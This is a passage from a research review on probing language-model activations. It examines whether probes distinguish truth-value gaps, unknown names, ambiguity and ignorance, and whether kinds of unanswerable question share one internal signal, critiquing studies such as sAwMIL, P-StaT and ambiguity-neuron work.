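Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether the models use the directions by cutting each statement off before its final name ("The city of Riga is in") and shifting the last activation along a probe's direction. They compared how this changed the probability of the correct ending and that of a random ending of the same length. At the larger of two shifts, the standardised difference was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction and 0.155 for the difference-of-averages direction. The effect was statistically significant in 41 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset for sAwMIL, and in 24 for the difference of averages.

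However, TTPD, a two-way probe that models truth and negation separately, reached 0.411, and the uncertainty ranges for 0.439 and 0.411 overlap almost completely. A probe therefore doesn't need a third class to find a direction that influences the output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not steer along the "neither" direction, so we don't know from this experiment whether it influences the output.

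Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the "true" and "false" directions. If truth and falsehood lay at opposite ends of a single axis, the two directions should have a cosine similarity of about −1, but they were less opposed than that. The effective rank of the two directions would be near 1 for a single axis and can be at most 2. For sAwMIL it was 1.93. They conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

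The training method could produce this result by itself. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented-name ones (0, 2), with equal numbers of each. Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites, and the invented names differ along a separate axis. The false and invented-name groups have a combined average of (−0.5, 1), so a difference-of-averages probe for "true" gets the direction (1.5, −1). The probe for "false" gets (−1.5, −1). Both directions point partly away from the invented names, so their cosine similarity is about −0.38 rather than −1. SVM directions would shift in the same way.

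If the invented-name statements sat halfway between true and false, the two directions in this example would remain exact opposites. The result therefore suggests that something other than an intermediate truth score distinguishes these statements.

### What the invented names have in common

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made names such as "Staakess" with a random process that strings letters together according to how often they follow one another in real names. They generated 500 city names and removed those that appeared in GeoNames, a database of places, or that closely resembled a city found by web search, which left 219. They then paired the remaining cities at random with invented countries. They used the same kind of process to make the medicines, conditions and nouns in the third class.

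"The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" differs from "The city of Mâcon is located in France" in at least three ways. The first sentence's names are unfamiliar strings of letters, and the model has no information about the claim. The names also refer to nothing, so on Strawson's approach the sentence has no truth value. The probe could be detecting any of these differences.

The probe can't be responding to failed reference itself. If a model has never come across a certain small town, nothing in its training shows that the town exists and "Staakess" doesn't. If the town's name is equally strange, it should produce the same internal state as "Staakess", even though a statement about the town has a truth value. At most, the model could have learned that names like these are usually made up.

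Unfamiliarity alone would be enough to identify the third class of city statements perfectly. The real cities come from GeoNames, and the researchers rejected any invented name that appeared there. A program could therefore pick out the third class by checking whether each city is in GeoNames, without representing truth or evidence.

The results for real statements also count against reading "neither" simply as lack of support. Models of this size must be ignorant of some facts about medicines, and by the official definition statements of those facts belong in the third class, but the probe rarely put them there. On the chat version of Gemma-7B, it classified 58% of the true medical statements as true, 5% as false and only 1% as neither, and abstained on 35%.

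This happened because every real statement was labeled true or false in training, whether or not the model knew the answer, so the probe learned to reserve "neither" for invented names. The researchers had removed medicines whose names never occur in common text collections, so the models may have known something about most of the rest. But with over a third of the true statements left undecided, it is hard to believe that the model had sufficient support for nearly all of them.

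Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran a sentence that makes no factual claim through Llama-3-8B, and the "neither" probe did not respond to any of its words. They count this as a success because the probe is meant to respond only where there is a claim to assess. This is a single example, and a sentence that makes no claim is different from a claim that has no truth value. Still, it shows that the probe does not classify everything that is neither true nor false as "neither".

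Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge the problem in general terms. They call the invented statements proxies and say further work should check whether the proxies "accurately capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous, or context-dependent facts".

### Familiar fiction

Fictional places don't exist either, but they appear in models' training data. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), including Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, used this to vary familiarity while every name still referred to nothing real. They collected statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and "Snozzberry is a type of berry", and labelled them "neither" even when they are true in the story. They then compared these with invented-name statements in 21 open models.

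The comparison is indirect. Dies and colleagues did not ask whether a probe puts fictional and invented statements in the same class. They asked how a model's verdicts on ordinary true statements change when some of the "neither" statements count as true. Their framework, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), does this in two ways:

- In the probing version, they retrain a probe with the fictional or invented statements relabelled as true, and then test it on true statements that it has not seen.
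- In the prompting version, they put 100 of the fictional or invented statements in front of a question such as whether Surat is in India. The model chooses between true, false and neither.

A retraction is a true statement that the model accepted before the change but no longer accepts. If a model first accepts 200 true statements and later accepts only 90 of them, the retraction rate is 110/200 = 0.55. Dies and colleagues found that invented statements generally caused more retractions than fictional ones, and that retraction rates in the prompting version often exceeded 0.5.

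The study included several controls for simpler explanations. One set of invented statements matched the fictional ones in how often pairs of neighbouring characters (bigrams) occur, so an unusual mix of letters is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A noise condition used random activations with similar statistics to the real ones in the probing version, and true statements from other subjects in the prompting version. The prompting version tests whether any long, irrelevant introduction has the same effect.

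Even with these controls, the fictional statements are both more familiar and better supported than the ones with unfamiliar names. "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" has an answer within its story, whereas "Staakess is in Marbate" has no story to supply one. Either familiarity or support could make the fictional statements less disruptive. The study contains no familiar statements that lack any kind of answer, such as claims about borderline cases.

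The two versions of the experiment also measure different things. Relabelling changes the probe but not the model, so a retraction in the probing version shows the relative positions of the groups of activations, not a change in the model's beliefs. In the prompting version, the model's answers do change. But after reading 100 statements about non-existent cities, the model may respond as if the task were a game, or choose "neither" because the context makes that option seem more relevant.

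Two sets of statements labeled "neither" have different effects, which is the most useful result for understanding what the third class contains. "Neither" is not a uniform category for these models, and familiarity seems to be part of the reason.

### Suspended belief

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (September 2026) applied sAwMIL to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They interpreted the label "true" as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended belief. This interpretation fits the definition of "neither" as lack of support much better than one based on truth-value gaps.

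Their aim was to measure how well a belief holds up alongside everything else the model does not reject. In their example, a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the belief about Oslo more fragile. They define the graded stability of a belief P as

stability of P = the share of other statements x, among those the model believes or suspends belief in, for which P(P | x) > t

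The threshold t is the lowest "true" score of any statement that the probe classifies as a belief. Running the sentence "Given x, P" through the model and probing its activations gives an estimate of P(P | x).

Graded stability seems to reflect a real property of the models, because among beliefs with similar scores, the less stable ones changed more under repeated user challenges in 83.3% of model-subject combinations. But suspended beliefs serve here mainly as background for tests of beliefs, so this result does not show what the "neither" signal consists of.

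The coherence test comes closer to addressing that question. It uses William Cooper and John Cantwell's three-valued rule for conditionals, under which "Given x, P" is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise has the same value as P. Scores for P, x and "Given x, P" are coherent if a single assignment of probabilities to the nine combinations of truth values for P and x could produce all of them. Few sets of scores were exactly coherent, but small adjustments were usually enough to make them so. The median adjustment ranged from 0.015 to 0.062 across the three subjects, for scores between 0 and 1.

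That result is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose P scores 0.90 for true, 0.04 for false and 0.06 for neither, and x scores 0.05 for false. The rule requires the "true" score of "Given x, P" to lie between 0.85 and 0.90. A probe that ignored the words "Given x" and repeated P's scores would pass. The test is harder to pass only when x has a considerable chance of being false, but the stability measure excludes every x that the model treats as false. Dies and colleagues also trained the probe for conditionals on labels that follow the Cooper–Cantwell rule, so some agreement with the rule is expected.

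Such coherence would not show that the models represent truth-value gaps either. The theories of vagueness differ in how they evaluate sentences such as "He is tall or he is not tall", and conditionals of the form "Given x, P" do not test that difference.

Reading "neither" as suspended belief also fits awkwardly with treating the three scores as probabilities of truth values, because a "neither" score of 1 can't describe both an attitude and a truth value. Someone who has no idea when the village post office opened suspends belief about "It opened before 1900", but is certain that the statement is true or false. Their probabilities should be about 0.5 for true, 0.5 for false and 0 for neither. Someone who is certain that "He is tall" is neither true nor false should have 0, 0 and 1. The probe learned from labels that put all the weight on "neither" for claims about unknown cities, so it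 tends towards 0, 0 and 1 for those claims, even though someone who suspends belief about them would have about 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

### Features for unknown names

There is independent evidence that models encode whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into component features. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for features that were active for one group of names but not the other.

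They found such features in the middle layers, and the best ones worked for all four types of name. A feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men", the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" and a player called Wilson Brown. Three of these four consist of ordinary words or names, so the feature does more than react to strange spelling. Features of this kind were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Those songs exist, and questions about them have answers, so the features don't activate only when a name refers to nothing.

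The features also affect whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every time, and when they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often. Strengthening the feature also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature instead made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

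All this suggests that sAwMIL's third class detects unknown names. A signal for unknown names would transfer from cities to medicines and words, as the probe did, and would appear in the middle layers, where the probe usually works best. The token positions are also consistent with this explanation. Ferrando and colleagues found their features at the last token of a name. In a statement about Staakess, sAwMIL learns from the part that completes the claim, "Marbate", which is also an unknown name.

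The probe would still have some use under this explanation. A model that fails to recognise a name usually lacks information about it, so an unknown-name signal is a fair guide to one common kind of ignorance. But the signal would miss ignorance about familiar things and would be unrelated to vagueness.

We can't tell which explanation is right from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's datasets, because their third class contains only statements with invented names. The next table lists other sentences that could distinguish the explanations. Each entry is the "neither" score we should expect if the probe tracks the property at the top of the column.

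| Sentence | Unknown name | Lack of support | Truth-value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Surat's first post office opened on a Tuesday" | low | high | low |
| "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" | low | low, if stories count as support | high, on Strawson's view |
| "A man of 178 cm is tall" | low | high | high, on theories with gaps |

The patterns differ, so even a few hundred sentences of each kind could rule out some of the explanations. The wording would still need controls, which a design that varies familiarity and determinacy independently would provide.

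An even easier test is to mix unfamiliar and familiar names. In "The city of Staakess is located in France", the claim lacks support but the final name is familiar. If the "neither" score is much lower than for "Staakess is located in Marbate", the probe was responding mostly to the unknown name at the end. If the score stays high, the model must be carrying information about Staakess forward to the end of the sentence. That would be consistent with the probe detecting lack of support, although a lasting trace of the first unknown name could have the same effect.

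Interventions could separate those two possibilities. Researchers could remove the unknown-name feature from the activations at "Staakess" and check whether the "neither" score at the end of the sentence persists. They could also steer the model along the "neither" direction. If it starts to decline questions about famous basketball players, the direction probably overlaps with the signal for unknown names. If it instead calls clear claims borderline or objects to their premises, the case that the direction represents indeterminacy would be much stronger.

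## Can ambiguity be read from activations apart from missing knowledge?

No model could know anything about the invented names in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's third class. Ambiguous questions make a better test, because a model can know all the relevant facts and still have no single right answer to give. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one.

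### The spread of a model's answers

A common way to measure uncertainty is to ask a model the same question several times and see how much its answers vary. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures this variation in meaning rather than wording. As Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, explain, a second model first groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "Holloway" and "It was Sterling Holloway" count as one. If p(k) is the share of answers in group k, then

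semantic entropy = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two meanings.

Suppose a well-informed model answers the snake question ten times, giving "Holloway" five times and "Johansson" five times. Another model answers the clear question "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" but has learned only that the actor was one of two people, so it guesses evenly between them. Semantic entropy is 1 bit in both cases, even though the first calls for asking the user which film they mean and the second for looking up the cast.

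A well-informed model may also show no spread across answers to an ambiguous question. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that models often settle on one reading of such a question with apparent confidence, and that their uncertainty scores are lower on these questions than on ones they get wrong. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that standard uncertainty measures do little better than chance on ambiguous questions.

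### Splitting the entropy by reading

If we know the possible readings of a question, we can divide the entropy of the answers into two parts:

H(answer) = average of H(answer | reading) + I(answer; reading)

The average is the uncertainty that remains after we tell the model which reading we mean. The last term is the information the reading carries about the answer, or how much specifying the film would narrow down the model's responses.

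Take a model that knows the 1967 film but guesses evenly between Johansson and another actor for the 2016 one. If both readings are equally likely, it says "Holloway" half the time and each of the other names a quarter of the time, for a total entropy of 1.5 bits. Its entropy is 0 for the 1967 film and 1 bit for the 2016 film, which averages 0.5. The remaining 1 bit is the information carried by the reading. Other models would divide up differently:

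| What the model does | Total | Average within a reading | Information from the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both films | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guesses between the same two actors for both films | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Knows 1967, guesses between two actors for 2016 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Says "Johansson" for both films | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decomposition distinguishes the model that knows both films from the one that guesses for both, although their total entropy is the same. But it misses the ambiguity when a model gives the same answer for both films. The last term measures how much the reading affects a model's answers, which depends on both the model's knowledge and the question.

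Researchers disagree about what to call the two terms. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, which compares possible settings of a model's parameters instead of readings of the question. Its average term is called aleatoric and its disagreement term epistemic. According to Walha and colleagues, Hou and colleagues (2024) replaced the parameter settings with clarifications of the question and swapped the labels. Disagreement between clarifications became aleatoric because it comes from the question, and the entropy left within each one became epistemic because it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. The epistemic label makes sense only if each clarified question has one right answer. "Name an actor in the 1967 film" has many, so even a fully informed model could vary its answers.

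*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) uses "epistemic" in its usual sense, a lack of knowledge. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) instead calls a wrong answer epistemic if the model asserts it confidently, and aleatoric if the model hedges or admits that it doesn't know. So a probe for "aleatoric uncertainty" could detect either ambiguity or admitted ignorance, depending on which definition its training labels follow.

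### Ambiguous questions and their clear rewrites

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for ambiguity in the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They paired each ambiguous question with a clear rewrite, such as "Who was the president in 1989?" with "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" Strictly, many of these questions are underspecified rather than ambiguous. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a question and trained logistic-regression probes on 400 questions of each kind. On 1,000 new questions of each kind, the probes were 91–97% accurate.

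A few entries of the activation carried most of the ambiguity signal. Zhang and colleagues ranked the entries by their weight in the probe, added random noise to the top ones, and looked for the largest drop in accuracy. They found one such entry in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and called them ambiguity-encoding neurons. They found the same entries with both datasets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA.

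They then steered the models on 500 ambiguous questions per dataset that the models normally answered directly. Changing only the ambiguity-encoding neurons made LLaMA decline or ask for clarification on 50–52% of the questions, Mistral on 18–24% and Gemma on 12–13%. Changing the whole activation raised these rates to 54–93%. Steering in the opposite direction made the models answer 17–56% of the questions they had declined.

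These results show that the neurons affect whether a model answers, but not that they do so by representing ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues derived the steering direction by comparing ambiguous questions that the model had declined with clear questions, so the direction may partly represent declining. Their judge also counted both requests for clarification and refusals for lack of information as successes, so a model that had only become less sure of its knowledge could have passed.

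Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, object that the rewrites differ systematically from the originals in wording. They also point out that the signal appears in early layers, which mostly process words rather than meaning. In Gemma, the single-neuron probe was over 90% accurate by layer 2.

I suspect that length is a large part of the explanation. Clear rewrites are usually longer because they add a year, a place or a name. Language models often have a few activation entries with very large values at the first token of any text. If such an entry is 500 at the first token and 0 elsewhere, its average across tokens is 50 for a ten-token question and about 36 for a fourteen-token one. A probe could then use that one entry to distinguish clear questions from ambiguous ones, without any information about ambiguity.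 Comparing clear and ambiguous questions of equal length would test this.

The rewrites surely included clear questions that the models couldn't answer, but Zhang and colleagues didn't label them separately. A model that knows nothing about Russian presidents lacks the knowledge to answer either version of the question, so ignorance alone is unlikely to explain accuracy above 90%, though it could still affect the score. In a check on 1,000 trivia questions, most of them unambiguous, the probes classified 89–99% as clear. One of the LLaMA probes wrongly classified 101 questions as ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that the same model gets about 17% of questions from this trivia collection wrong, or roughly 170 in 1,000. Anywhere from none to all of the 101 errors could therefore have been on questions the model couldn't answer.

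The trivia check is also weaker evidence than it looks. Staliūnaitė and colleagues put the share of ambiguous questions in the collection at about 16%. One of the Mistral probes flagged only 1.5% of the collection, so it must have missed at least nine out of ten ambiguous questions. Trivia questions also tend to be longer than search queries, so a probe that detected length rather than ambiguity would classify most of them as clear.

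### Clear medical questions and their vague rewrites

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, instead started with clear medical exam questions and had a language model make them vaguer by omitting clinical details, using less specific words or adding mild contradictions. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the question, which avoids the averaging problem. Across four models and three test sets, the probe's AUROC for telling vague questions from clear ones ranged from 0.89 to nearly 1, compared with 0.45–0.62 for semantic entropy.

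This study also has no separate group of clear but unknown questions, but we can infer from its results that the probe doesn't detect the model's inability to answer. Liu and colleagues tested whether the probe could improve answers by replacing each vague question it flagged with the clear original, as if a user had clarified it. On one exam, the probe flagged almost all the vague questions, yet BioMistral-7B still answered only 41% correctly after the replacements, so it must get most of the clear versions wrong. The probe's AUROC on the same exam was 0.9997, which means it scored almost every vague question higher than almost every clear one, including the clear questions that the model couldn't answer.

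The probe could be detecting the style of the rewrites, since a language model wrote the vague versions of exam questions written by people. The probe transferred between exams, but the vague questions in all of them were produced by the same kind of rewriting. Even a perfect probe would group several problems together here, because a question with a mild contradiction is not ambiguous in the same way as one with a missing detail.

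The probe-guided clarifications raised accuracy by 5–18 percentage points. The test didn't measure how well the probe avoids needless requests for clarification, because all the questions were vague. A system that always asked for clarification would have done about as well or better.

### Ambiguity and error in the same questions

Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the original AmbigQA questions rather than rewrites. Human annotators had labeled each question ambiguous or unambiguous, and the researchers recorded activations at the last token of the model's answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers trained on these activations detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.71 in the last layer and 0.73 in a middle layer. Semantic entropy and five other uncertainty measures reached only 0.54 or 0.55. The classifiers' scores are far below those for rewritten questions, which suggests that much of the earlier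 success came from differences in wording.

This comparison set does include clear questions that the model got wrong. Llama-3.1-8B answered 63% of the unambiguous questions correctly and 60% of the ambiguous ones, counting any accepted answer as correct. A classifier that detected every wrong answer and nothing else would have an AUROC for ambiguity of 0.5 + (0.63 − 0.60)/2, or about 0.51. So missing knowledge, at least as measured by wrong answers, can't explain an AUROC of 0.73. Differences in topic still could, for example if questions about sport and television are more often ambiguous.

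The signal was much weaker on trivia questions that a language model had labeled for ambiguity. Predictions from the activations scored only 0.54 and 0.56, no better than the uncertainty measures.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues mainly wanted to predict whether a model's answer was wrong. They trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and weighted the two by the estimated probability that the question was ambiguous. They scored the result by how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most doubtful answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, this method raised the score from 0.42 to 0.51 with semantic entropy as the only uncertainty measure, and from 0.56 to 0.57 with all six measures.

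Estimated ambiguity often helped more than the actual labels. For the weakest of the six measures on trivia questions, the labels left the score at 0.20, while the estimates raised it to 0.57. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that continuous probabilities are more useful than yes-or-no labels. But the estimates predicted the labels with an AUROC of only 0.62, and such rough predictions shouldn't help so much more than the labels themselves. More likely, the estimates also contain information about whether the model is wrong, in which case they mix ambiguity with ignorance again.

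Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested the relation between ambiguity and error more directly. They trained probes on the ambiguity labels of 1,000 AmbigQA questions, then used the probes to predict whether three models would answer difficult exam questions correctly. The AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.68. On one set of exam questions, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.56, while a probe trained on the model's correctness on easy questions scored 0.74. Hager and colleagues conclude that ambiguity and correctness are too dissimilar for a probe to generalise from one to the other.

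We should expect this if ambiguity and ignorance have different internal signals. But the task also changed from short factual questions to multiple-choice science exams, and many probes transfer badly between tasks. A fairer comparison would use a probe trained to predict correctness on the same AmbigQA questions.

### A larger model as a stand-in for what is knowable

An older approach avoids human labels. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied individual tokens in ordinary text. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" can continue in many ways. They looked for places where a small model was unsure of the next token and checked whether a larger model was confident. If it was, they classed the small model's uncertainty as epistemic, because the answer was evidently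 knowable. If the larger model was about as unsure, they classed the uncertainty as "aleatoric-like".

Linear probes on the activations of LLaMA 7B predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.93–0.94 on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training ended, and 0.79–0.88 on code, forum posts and parliamentary proceedings. Ahdritz and colleagues restricted the test to tokens on which the small model was similarly unsure, so a threshold on that model's entropy reached only 0.54. They also left out intermediate cases. When these were included, the probes' accuracy for the pairing with LLaMA 65B fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

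They also tried a method that needs no probe. They put a possible completion in front of the prompt, as if it came from another document, and checked whether the small model copied it. The model should copy the completion when it lacks a fact, but be less likely to when it represents many continuations as good. This method separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.61–0.71 in LLaMA models, but did little better than chance in Pythia models.

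The comparison set included clear but unknown facts, but some of them had the wrong label for our purposes. If neither model has learned when a village post office opened, both will give uncertain predictions of the date, and the method will class the uncertainty as aleatoric-like. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this source of error. The method draws its boundary between what a larger model has learned and everything else, and that boundary would move with a still larger model. A prompt can also have many possible continuations without being ambiguous, as with "Vänern is", which is an unfinished sentence rather than a question with two readings.

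### Ambiguity for a particular model

Most of these labels define ambiguity as a property of the question. Tang and colleagues call this world ambiguity and distinguish it from model ambiguity, which is based only on the valid answers a given model can produce. The snake question has two valid answers, but a model with information about only the 2016 film can produce just one.

Researchers have estimated which answers a model has available by asking it to list all plausible answers, write a clarified question for each, and then answer those questions afresh. They keep an answer only if the model reliably returns to it. For example, they keep "Johansson" if the model writes "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?" and then reliably answers "Johansson". A kept answer can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

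Tang and colleagues count a question as ambiguous for a model if the model has at least two valid answers available. Most existing ambiguity measures were close to chance at predicting this. A probe trained on ordinary ambiguity labels could fail in the same way, even if it reliably detected questions with several readings.

Under Tang and colleagues' rule, a model abstains when it has no available answer, answers when it has one, and asks for clarification when it has two or more. This seems wrong for a model that knows there are two films but knows the cast of only one. It should still ask which film the user means, because answering "Johansson" would mislead someone who had just watched the 1967 version. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer. These cases matter most for separating ambiguity from ignorance, because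 they involve both.

### Measuring readings instead of answers

In September 2026, Nahum and colleagues argued that researchers should measure ambiguity without looking at answers. If each reading leads to one certain answer and the answers all differ, the information term in the decomposition equals the entropy of the readings, so the answers add nothing. When these conditions fail, the answers can be misleading. In the snake example, the two readings have an entropy of 1 bit for every model in the table, but the information term is 0 for models that give the same answers for both films.

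The information term can also be too high because the model is sensitive to wording. Suppose a question has only one reading, but we clarify it in two equivalent ways. A model answers "Holloway" 90% of the time with one wording and 10% of the time with the other, and names a second actor the rest of the time. The information term is then about 0.53 bits, although the question isn't ambiguous.

Nahum and colleagues have a language model list possible clarifications, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy across the groups. They can also weight the readings by plausibility. For "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", most people mean the American bill, so equal weights would exaggerate the ambiguity. Across three benchmarks, their method detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.63, versus 0.61 for methods that use answers. It also generated 4 to 26 times less text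 than those methods, and its estimates correlated less with the model's lack of knowledge.

The gain in accuracy is small, and the method still depends partly on what the model knows. A model that has never come across the 2016 film can't list it as a possible reading. But a model can know that a film exists without knowing its cast, so the method should at least be able to detect ambiguity in questions the model can't answer.

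### The boundary moves with the context

Following earlier work, Liang and colleagues (November 2026) hold that uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic only relative to a context, which includes the chosen inputs and outputs. Two classes of objects may overlap when we measure only one feature, and then no amount of data on that feature would separate them. If we can measure a second feature that does separate them, the same uncertainty becomes reducible.

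For the snake question, the extra feature could be an earlier message about watching the 1967 film. That message would settle the reading, just as a user's reply does in Kirchhof and colleagues' objection. The choice of outputs also matters, because "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different outputs if we compare text strings but the same output if we compare meanings.

A researcher who trains an ambiguity probe therefore has to say which context the labels assume. Changing the context can also test the probe without rewriting any questions. The researcher can put a sentence that clarifies the question's meaning before the question, and compare the probe's score with its score after an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If only the clarifying sentence lowers the score, the question's wording and length can't be the reason. The score should fall even when the sentence specifies a film that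 the model knows nothing about, because the question then has a single answer, which the model lacks.

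## Do different kinds of unanswerable question share one internal signal?

A model should respond differently to an ambiguous question, an unsolved problem and a question about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. But it might represent all three the same way, as questions it can't answer as asked. A probe for that shared signal would not help us separate ignorance from indeterminacy.

Researchers investigate this with transfer tests, in which they train a probe on one kind of unanswerable question and apply it to another kind without further training. If the probe still scores unanswerable questions higher than answerable ones, the two kinds of unanswerable question may share a signal.

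Good transfer may come from wording, for instance if the unanswerable questions are longer in both datasets. Poor transfer can occur even when the signal is shared. Suppose every kind of unanswerable question adds 1 to the first entry of a two-entry activation. In the training data, the unanswerable questions also come from a different source, and their style adds 5 to the second entry. A difference-of-averages probe then gets the direction (1, 5), so it mostly measures style. On questions that all have the same style, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each entry, its AUROC is only about 0.61, while a probe that read the first entry alone would reach 0.92.

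### Questions about a passage

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They used three datasets, SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, in which each question comes with a text that may or may not contain the answer. For each dataset, they trained a logistic-regression probe on the last-layer activation at the first token of the model's reply, using 800 examples, half of them unanswerable. On three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters, every probe had an F1 score above 75 out of 100 on its own dataset. The probes scored lower on the other datasets, but still well above a baseline that used first-layer activations, which don't yet carry any context.

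That baseline is too easy to beat, because a first-layer activation contains nothing about the rest of the question or the passage. An erasure experiment gives better evidence. When Slobodkin and colleagues removed the linearly readable information about answerability from Flan-UL2's activations, the model's F1 score for recognising unanswerable SQuAD questions fell from 50 to 31. So the model was using at least some of that information.

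In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) looked for a single unanswerability direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B. They instructed the models to write "unanswerable" when a passage didn't contain the answer. To get candidate directions, they subtracted the average activation for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, at every layer and at several token positions after the question. They added each direction to the activations and kept the one that most raised the probability of the word "unanswerable".

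When Lavi and colleagues applied this direction to new datasets, the share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for a logistic-regression probe. Much of the remaining difficulty was with the threshold. After they reset it for each new dataset, the direction's F1 score was on average only 2.6% below that of directions derived from that dataset.

Adding enough of the direction made the models abstain on about 97% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95% of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced these rates to 19% and 2%. The direction clearly controls abstention. But Lavi and colleagues selected it for its effect on the word "unanswerable", so it may represent the decision to write that word more than the recognition that an answer is missing. The steering experiments on ambiguity neurons had a similar weakness. A model that gives the same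 reply for many different reasons probably has some shared signal for giving it.

Lavi and colleagues also tested their directions on two datasets with other kinds of unanswerable question. On SelfAware, which includes philosophical and subjective questions, F1 scores were 71–79 after they reset the threshold. On CREPE, which consists of forum questions with false presuppositions, F1 scores were 59–62. Random guessing would score about 50 if the two classes were equal in size. SelfAware is easy to classify for other reasons, so its higher scores are weak evidence for a signal that covers more than missing passages.

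### Three grounds of unanswerability

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, compared three grounds of unanswerability, with two datasets for each.

| Why there is no answer | Datasets | Illustration | Ignorance or indeterminacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question omits information | SUM, UMWP | How much does a baker earn from 54 muffins, if nobody gives the price? | Indeterminacy (underspecification) |
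| The passage omits information | SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue | What came after Early Gothic, if the passage stops there? | Ignorance, for a reader who has only the passage |
| Nobody knows ("known-unknowns") | SelfAware, KUQ | Did we invent mathematics or discover it? | Mixed |

They tested six instruction-tuned models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. Each dataset had about 600 questions, half of them unanswerable. They trained logistic-regression probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt. In the transfer tests, they froze both the probe and the scaling of its inputs.

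On their own datasets, the probes had average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98. They also transferred well between datasets of the same kind, with AUROCs of 0.77–0.97 between the two mathematics datasets and 0.77–0.90 between the two passage datasets. In MuSiQue, every question appears twice, once with the paragraph needed to answer it and once with a similar paragraph in its place. This makes the MuSiQue result especially useful, because a probe can't succeed by recognising questions that sound unanswerable.

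Known-unknowns, by contrast, found that probes trained on SelfAware had an AUROC of about 0.995 on SelfAware itself but only 0.46–0.57 on SUM, which is close to guessing.

Transfer between mathematics and passages matters more for the contrast between ignorance and indeterminacy. A sales problem without a price has no determinate answer, while the question about Early Gothic has one that the passage omits. At one choice of layer, probes transferred between the two with AUROCs of 0.66–0.94, which suggests a common signal for missing information that doesn't depend on whether a determinate answer exists. But at another layer, the range was 0.38–0.94 for SQuAD and 0.17–0.90 for MuSiQue. An AUROC of 0.17 means that the probe ranks a random unanswerable question and a random answerable one in the wrong order 83% of the time.

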